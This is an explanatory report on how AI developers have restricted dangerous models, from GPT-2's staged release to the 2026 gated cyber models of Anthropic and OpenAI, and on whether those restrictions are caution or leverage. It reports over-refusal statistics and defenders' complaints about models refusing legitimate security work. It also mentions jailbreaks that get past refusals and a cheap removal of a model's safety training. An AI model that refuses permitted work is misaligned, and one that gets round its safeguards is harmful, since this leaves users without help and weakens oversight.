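# When an AI Developer Restricts a Dangerous Model: Telling Caution from Strategic Leverage

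## What is a staged release, and how can it give a developer power?

In a staged release, a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to successively wider groups instead of to everyone at once. Developers have done this when they thought a model could do serious harm in the wrong hands. In the simplest form, a company announces that its model is too dangerous for the public, gives access to a few organisations it chooses, and keeps using the model itself. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, got access through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

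A staged release may well protect people. A tool for breaking into computers should do less damage with fifty known users than with millions of unknown ones. But the company also gets to decide who can use something that other firms and governments want. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the company is being cautious or seeking power, since a careful company and an ambitious one would word it in much the same way.

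Gating, which is narrower than staged release, means limiting a model, or some of its capabilities, to users whom the developer or a government has approved. A staged release often starts with gated access and ends in general availability, meaning release to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, but that last step is not guaranteed. Even general availability may not include all of a model's capabilities, because developers commonly add safeguards, which block, weaken or reroute the model's answers to requests that they judge dangerous. Restrictions on outsiders do not affect internal use, which is the developer's own use of a model, including to build the next one.

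The main reason not to withhold a dangerous model entirely is that its capabilities are often dual-use, meaning that they serve both attack and defence. A search for flaws in software can help an intruder break in or help the software's maker repair them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report written largely by academics together with staff of the AI laboratory OpenAI, raised the possibility that trusted organisations might share some offensive security research among themselves to find vulnerabilities, although the same research would do harm if it spread widely. Restricting a model to selected users follows the same reasoning, and it requires somebody to decide whom to trust.

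### Hosted models and published weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, often billions of numbers stored in a file. The developer can publish the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Or it can keep the file on its own servers and let users send requests and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Users can then use the model without getting the information needed to reproduce it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

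This lets the host watch for suspicious activity, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, pointed out that a developer loses all of these controls over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The new owner can retrain the model, remove its safety training and pass the result on. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for less than $200 of computing.

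A developer that starts with narrow access can widen it later, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, called this an "access ratchet". It gives a developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is a good reason to start with narrow access, whatever else the developer may want.

A developer that hosts a model can still lose some control over it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that approved users can share their passwords or their screens. She also cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer offered in hosted form before the planned release of the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Users can also train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, which is why Shevlane suggested quotas on requests. Still, a developer keeps far more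 control by hosting a model than by publishing its weights. That control is the reason for both the case for caution and the worry about power, because it lets the developer cut off competitors as well as criminals.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 remains the usual comparison, though the model is trivial by 2026 standards. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared the two cases and noted that the later one came with real evidence of danger.

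GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs more coherently than earlier models could. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

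In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The plan to release in stages came later, and the term "staged release" appeared in an update in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the releases: a version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the complete 1.5 billion in November. Between stages OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. OpenAI used the findings to decide on the next release. In a survey by the partners at Cornell University, the largest model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI counted that small difference as a reason to release the largest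 model.

Critics had reached their conclusions well before then. Machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton reported in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) that Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Anandkumar also told VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement while academics could not get it. It also rejected OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it and then making it public. In February, OpenAI had no vendor to warn and no publication date.

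Lipton himself thought there might be some truth on both sides, and that seems about right. OpenAI's staff had talked about misuse for some time, but the laboratory also had a record of winning outsize publicity for immature work. The charge stuck for another reason too. For his doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community, some of them at OpenAI, and noticed that a powerful new capability is usually grounds for credit as well as alarm. A laboratory can hardly warn that its model is dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough, and rival researchers heard that claim and discounted the warning.

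A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane in an interview that the lab had worried about misuse, but had also wanted to break symbolically with the habit of publishing everything, so that the field would have some practice before the stakes rose. Google had just published work on a related model and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application. The interviewee remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." An insider's recollection warrants some caution, but this one is candid, and it describes both a fear of harm and a wish to set the terms of the debate.

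Several groups soon built comparable models. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced in June that he would publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and a safety researcher. His copy later proved weaker than the original. Two computer-science graduates of Brown University published a full-sized replica in August, and a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Google had supplied the computing for these projects, much of it free, so the groups that undercut OpenAI's restriction had commercial help. One of the Brown graduates told Shevlane that Google stood to gain when people trained such models on its chips.

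Shevlane judged that the staged release partly succeeded, keeping a model of this quality from malicious users for about four to seven months. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI would have found the same if the model had been harmless, so the finding does not show that the delay was justified. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than OpenAI had first believed. Perhaps the fairest verdict at the time came from Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staging was not much use for a model others could copy so easily, but that it might set a precedent.

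### From withholding files to controlling access

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and let approved users reach the model through an interface. Shevlane calls this structured access, meaning a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from modifying or copying it to get round the controls. GPT-2's release does not meet this definition, because OpenAI only chose which files to publish, and anyone who had a file could do anything with it. With GPT-3, the company could decide which uses to allow, which to ban (such as spam) and which to consider case by case. Shevlane noted that OpenAI used the interface partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

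Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face, put the options in order. Her gradient of release has six levels:

- fully closed, with no access outside the developer
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through a website or similar interface
- access through the cloud or an API
- downloadable weights
- fully open, with the training data and all other components

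A developer can restrict access to a model that is hosted, offered through an API or downloadable, though Solaiman thought restrictions on downloads were unreliable. In her review of systems from 2018 to 2022, she found that restrictions had become more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. She acknowledged that such models may need more care. She also warned that a developer that restricts a model keeps making critical decisions, which contribute to a concentration of power.

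Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) raised this worry in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They described release as a trade-off in which openness helps people who mean harm, and restriction can give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They did not say which risk was greater. They called for established institutions to govern such choices, partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse "as an excuse" for keeping advances to themselves.

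Shevlane partly answered the complaint about the developer's power. He argued that publishing a model lets every user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so it is a poor form of democracy. The weak also don't always gain most from a technology that everyone can have. Making handcuffs widely available, for example, does not spread the power to arrest people. This is a good reply to the claim that publication by itself equalises power, but a weaker defence of the developer. Shevlane acknowledged this. He thought the developer's power could be distributed only by placing structured access within a wider system of rules set by governments or independent bodies, and until such rules exist, the developer keeps that power.

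### Intention, effect and position

In this report, strategic leverage means the power to influence rivals, customers or governments because they need access that one party controls. A developer has commercial leverage through the terms on which it sells or refuses access. It has technical leverage when it builds its next model with the help of a restricted model that rivals cannot use. It has informational leverage when it knows what a restricted model can do and others have to rely on its account. It has political leverage when officials have a reason to stay on good terms with it because they want access or advice about the danger.

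People arguing about restricted models often confuse three things: what the developer intends, what the restriction does, and how much power it gives the developer. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI's intentions in restricting GPT-2 were mixed. The restriction caused a delay of some months, but it gave OpenAI little power because others could copy the model for an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's intentions were also mixed with GPT-3, but that restriction gave it much more power because outside developers needed its approval to build on the model.

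Critics often infer a developer's intention from the position of power that a staged release gives it. When Anthropic later put a Mythos-class model on general sale with safeguards, Marcus concluded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had played the media. Perhaps it had, but a company that had been waiting for adequate safeguards would also have sold the model once it thought it had them. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a sincere fear of misuse as proof that the arrangement is harmless.

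Restricting a model can be a sincere precaution and also give the developer power. A company may restrict a model because it honestly expects attacks, and may prevent some, but dozens of large firms may then depend on its goodwill for access. That dependence may outlast the company's good intentions. The people who imposed the restriction can leave or come under pressure from investors, and their successors will still control who gets access.

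## How have Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their most capable models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models since April 2026, mainly because of the damage the models can do to other people's computers. Anthropic first limited access to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI started with a programme that vetted security workers and gave them versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. By the autumn the two companies had similar arrangements, in which the public gets a powerful model with safeguards and approved users get one with some safeguards removed.

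### April 2026: a chosen list and a vetting programme

Some months earlier, OpenAI had reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately weakened systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue this trend.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain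 critical software also got access, though the announcement did not name them. Participants were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code that others rely on.

Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

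Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start fixing software flaws before attackers had similar capabilities. In the weeks before the announcement, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. It added that these capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". That remark shows that Anthropic was thinking about power between states as well as crime, though it is not an argument for restricting a model.

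Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. This was more of a release plan than OpenAI had offered when it first withheld GPT-2. But Anthropic did not say how good the safeguards had to be, and it would decide for itself when they were good enough.

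The announcement gave outsiders no way to apply for Mythos Preview unless they maintained open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations instead pressing Anthropic for access behind the scenes over two months. Even CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, got full access only in June, according to unnamed sources in DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

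OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, let vetted security researchers and organisations use a version of an OpenAI model with fewer guardrails. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that OpenAI had limited one such version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, let approved defenders look for bugs, study malicious software and analyse how attacks worked.

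OpenAI presented this as a way of spreading access. The first of five pillars in its April cybersecurity action plan was "Democratizing cyber defense". When it enlarged the programme in August, it wrote that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial". The idea was that anyone doing genuine defensive work could qualify, so OpenAI would not be choosing users arbitrarily.

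An application process can still let in very few people. According to AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI tightened its programme on 30 April and restricted its cyber model to verified defenders. TechCrunch ran the headline "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too". In June, OpenAI at first gave an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners (CyberMaterial), fewer than Anthropic had started with.

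### June 2026: one model in two versions

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to its list. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

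This is a sensible way to rank applicants if places are scarce. But Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The enlarged list had room for at most about one in a thousand of them, and the rest were too numerous to select by hand.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on one underlying model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the system passes Fable 5 users' risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. It does the same with some requests that look like attempts at distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers. Anthropic lifts some of these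 safeguards for Mythos 5.

Software filters called classifiers decide which requests Fable 5 answers itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that, in early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers. That figure covers all users, so it gives little indication of how often a security researcher would have been turned away. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was twice the price of Opus 4.8 but 60% less than Mythos Preview.

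The split changed what Anthropic was restricting. Under Glasswing, organisations outside the list could not use the model at all, so a software firm among them also missed out on a better tool for ordinary programming. After June, that firm could buy the tool. Anthropic still controlled something that security companies badly wanted, but it had given up much of its leverage over everyone else.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that safe general access would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told her that the company released the model because it had become more confident in the guardrails.

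The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without blocking defenders. The safeguards on Fable 5 are less precise than that. Penn called them deliberately conservative and accepted that they would divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic could therefore release the model without having solved the harder problem. This doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted an imprecise filter in June but not in April. It may have needed the time to build and test one, but it was also about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to hurry.

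The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and Anthropic later restored it.

### August 2026: Daybreak and the completion rates

OpenAI had meanwhile renamed its security work Daybreak, a change The Hacker News (2026) dated to May. In early August it delayed its next general model, Astra, saying it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework for rating the dangers of its own models. On 10 August it split Daybreak into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) linked the split to defenders' complaints about high refusal rates at all the leading laboratories.

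The two tiers correspond to two safeguards. The first is a set of filters that screen requests for signs of misuse. The second is the model's training, which makes it decline certain requests even when the filters let them through. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's public flagship. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to decline less, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released that day.

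OpenAI measured the difference in its own test, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company gave the models advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack, and counted how often they complied. Standard Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol's training already led it to refuse nearly all of them. Retraining produced the large jump. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3% of the requests, so researchers OpenAI had already vetted could still expect a refusal more than four times in ten.

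The percentages measure only willingness. To measure skill, OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full attack. In the standard setting, Sol under Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol also did better at finding flaws in a body of code and writing them up, perhaps because the cyber model wrote shorter reports. (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the cyber model had won every test, but OpenAI's account contradicts this.) The public model therefore already had much of the dangerous skill, but strangers could not easily use that skill because the model refused their requests.

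The main weakness of gating by safeguard is that somebody may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals. The public model may then do for them much of what it would do for an approved user. OpenAI's completion rates measure how often the model answers requests, not how well its refusals hold up against a determined attacker. Under the original Glasswing arrangement, outsiders could not jailbreak the model because they had no access to it. But safeguards deny the public far less, since millions of people can use the model for other work without individual approval.

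The 2.0% figure also understates how useful Daybreak Blue is, because OpenAI chose requests near the offensive end of security work, while Blue is for jobs such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue filled a real gap. He said Hugging Face's own responders had been unable to use frontier models during a recent security incident there.

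OpenAI controlled access to both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. In September it also began requiring individual users to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes an account harder to steal. It released Astra widely that month. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not make all of the model's cyber capabilities equally accessible. Anthropic had taken two months to go from restricting a model to selling a public version of its successor, while OpenAI took about one month.

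### August to October 2026: Anthropic turns to applications

Anthropic had run a Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing since April. Security workers could apply for lighter safeguards on the company's less powerful models, but the program did not give them access to Mythos. Anthropic began combining the two programs in August.

Anthropic's first step was to sell Mythos 5's results without giving customers direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), it argued that the worst risks arise when a user can steer a model directly. It therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code the customer owns and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack because the product does not let them enter such a request.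 Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way, and set aside $35 million in credits for protecting open-source software.

This design reconciles safety with wide access better than either a list or a refusal. But it suits only tasks that someone has set up in advance, and a researcher looking for an unfamiliar kind of flaw will usually need to talk to the model. Attackers can also use a list of flaws, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code.

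On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos itself to applicants. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models blocked most security work to limit what malicious users could do, but that defenders still needed the strongest capabilities. The expanded programme had three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1, then the newest restricted model.

The company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out what each tier allows:

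- Defense Access covers everyday protective work, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming suspected flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems to test their defences, for up to 75 approved users in an organisation.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 approved users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

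Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Both targets are much shorter than two months of lobbying. Anthropic moved the original Glasswing members into Specialized Access, its narrowest tier, so they did not have to reapply.

### How matters stand in December 2026

Both companies have since released stronger models under these programmes. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). It offered the model first to a small number of approved customers because the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). OpenAI rates the model Critical and plans to extend it to every Daybreak Red customer (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates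 It Critical*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 9 November with Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for approved users, again built on one underlying model.

| Who the user is | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 with safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Approved defender | Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 with safeguards adjusted for defence (Defense Access) | Fewer refusals on some general models, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra (Daybreak Blue) |
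| Approved tester of defences | The same models with safeguards adjusted for authorised attacks (Red Team Access) | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) |
| Smallest group | The same models for testing critical systems (Specialized Access) | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |

Each company has adopted part of the other's original approach. Anthropic now has an application form with published tiers, and OpenAI gives its newest cyber model to a select group before other approved customers. According to its help page, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so the process still involves a lot of judgement. A large security firm will find that ability easier to demonstrate than a lone researcher will. It is hard to see how OpenAI could apply this standard without favouring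 some legitimate defenders over others, despite what it has said about democratising access.

The middle tiers differ more than they appear to in the table. An individual researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, but one with Daybreak Blue gets no cyber model and faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the general public. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers. Until it does, Blue, the wider of OpenAI's two tiers, gives defenders little help with the company's strongest general models.

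Anthropic charges the same for its restricted model as for the public version, while OpenAI charges more for its restricted model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same price for the restricted version, which has lighter safeguards. That is about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview in April. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20 and $100, well above OpenAI's general GPT-6 models. However, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, far more than Anthropic has announced. If Anthropic is using its restrictions to gain an advantage, it is not doing so by charging approved users more than the public.

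Anthropic's published test results show how far it has shifted from restricting access to models to relying on safeguards. Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, had more hacking ability than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was still keeping for approved users. On a test that asks models to rediscover known flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% when Anthropic ran it without safeguards, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. It also scored higher on a broader test of cyber skills, by 67.6% to 61.7%. Mythos 5.2 has since outscored both models, with 89.6% on the first test and 76.3% on the second, but only safeguards protect the public from Opus 5.5's hacking ability.

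On 30 November, Anthropic extended its programme further into government by offering Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through GovCloud, an Amazon service for sensitive government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). These teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, as companies do.

Google builds leading models and is one of Anthropic's main rivals, but in these programmes it is a customer and a distributor. As a launch partner in Glasswing, it got early use of a restricted model on Anthropic's terms. It now helps to supply that model's successors, and approved organisations can use Mythos through its cloud service. Google also repaired the flaw in Chrome that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

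## Was the danger real, and did restricting access reduce it?

A developer that restricts a model out of caution assumes that releasing it would have added to the danger people already faced, and that restricting it reduced that danger. Either assumption can be true without the other, since a developer might successfully restrict a harmless model or fail to contain a dangerous one. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for checking both, because outside organizations measured what it could do and Anthropic published figures on what defenders did with it.

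### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

Attackers need two skills to break into a system through its software. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in the code. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack, for instance by finding the input that makes a program run the intruder's commands. Defenders mostly need discovery, since they can usually fix a flaw without exploiting it, although a working exploit does prove that the flaw is real. A leap in exploit development is therefore more worrying than a leap in discovery, and Anthropic claimed both.

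Anthropic's announcement gave three examples of flaws that it said Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. The model also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. Hand-picked examples show what a model can do at its best, but not how often it does it. Results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, allow a rough comparison with an earlier model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times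 as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran more controlled tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network with flaws planted in it. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

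AISI later got a newer version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

These ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many organisations have small, weakly defended networks.

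In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and even a three-month lead would be a real jump.

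Epoch AI was much less sure about discovering flaws, for which it had no good benchmark. It counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had made public, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free model usage, and organisations that search much more for flaws will find more even with an older model.

The case of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its developers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported five problems in the code. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview might match an elite security researcher at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Mythos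 Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of how severe a flaw was. These help because people must check every report before acting on it.

### The case that cheaper models could do the same

The best-known challenge came from Aisle, a security firm that sells its own flaw-finding system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found and exploited without human help. Only one model recovered the full reasoning behind a harder, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

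A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after it had been fixed. Fort reran the test on six models, three times each, with the repaired code. Only one model was right every time, and three were wrong every time. A model that flags both the broken and the repaired code gives its user very little information, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker than it sounds. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, also objected that Aisle had told the models where to look and given them hints. Fort had acknowledged that the experiments did not test a search through a whole body of code, which is much harder than finding a flaw in a selected passage.

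Aisle's ordinary work is better evidence for its case. Since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in one security release. Aisle used a mix of models, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. A firm could clearly do serious vulnerability research without Mythos, at least if it had the expertise to build a good system around a weaker model.

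Aisle's tests are much weaker evidence against the claim about exploits. The FreeBSD attack was too large to send in one piece, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several proposed other approaches, which Fort did not test. Fort suggested that this inventive step distinguished Mythos-class models from the small ones, though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models had proper tools.

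Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" but agreed that the new models wrote effective exploits without human involvement. He thought defenders had an advantage for the moment, because an AI can find a flaw for repair more easily than it can find and exploit one. He expected that advantage to shrink as more powerful models reached the public. By June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence doesn't support so strong a denial, but Schneier, Fort and Epoch AI all thought Anthropic's claims about exploits were better supported than its claims about finding flaws.

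### Marginal risk, and how long it lasted

Marginal risk is the harm a release would add beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If criminals can already do nearly everything a new model would help them do, withholding it prevents little harm. A model's marginal risk can therefore fall as other models catch up, even if its own capabilities don't change.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, no other model had completed The Last Ones, and Anthropic estimated that rivals would need six to eighteen months to release something similar. By the end of the month, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on various capture-the-flag tasks. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is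 as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model. If GPT-5.5 was fully as capable as Mythos Preview and fully open to the public, Anthropic's restriction had little left to protect after three weeks.

Both points need qualifying. AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version, and when AISI tested that one, it completed the range on 6 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI added that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had also put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so the public could not use its full hacking ability.

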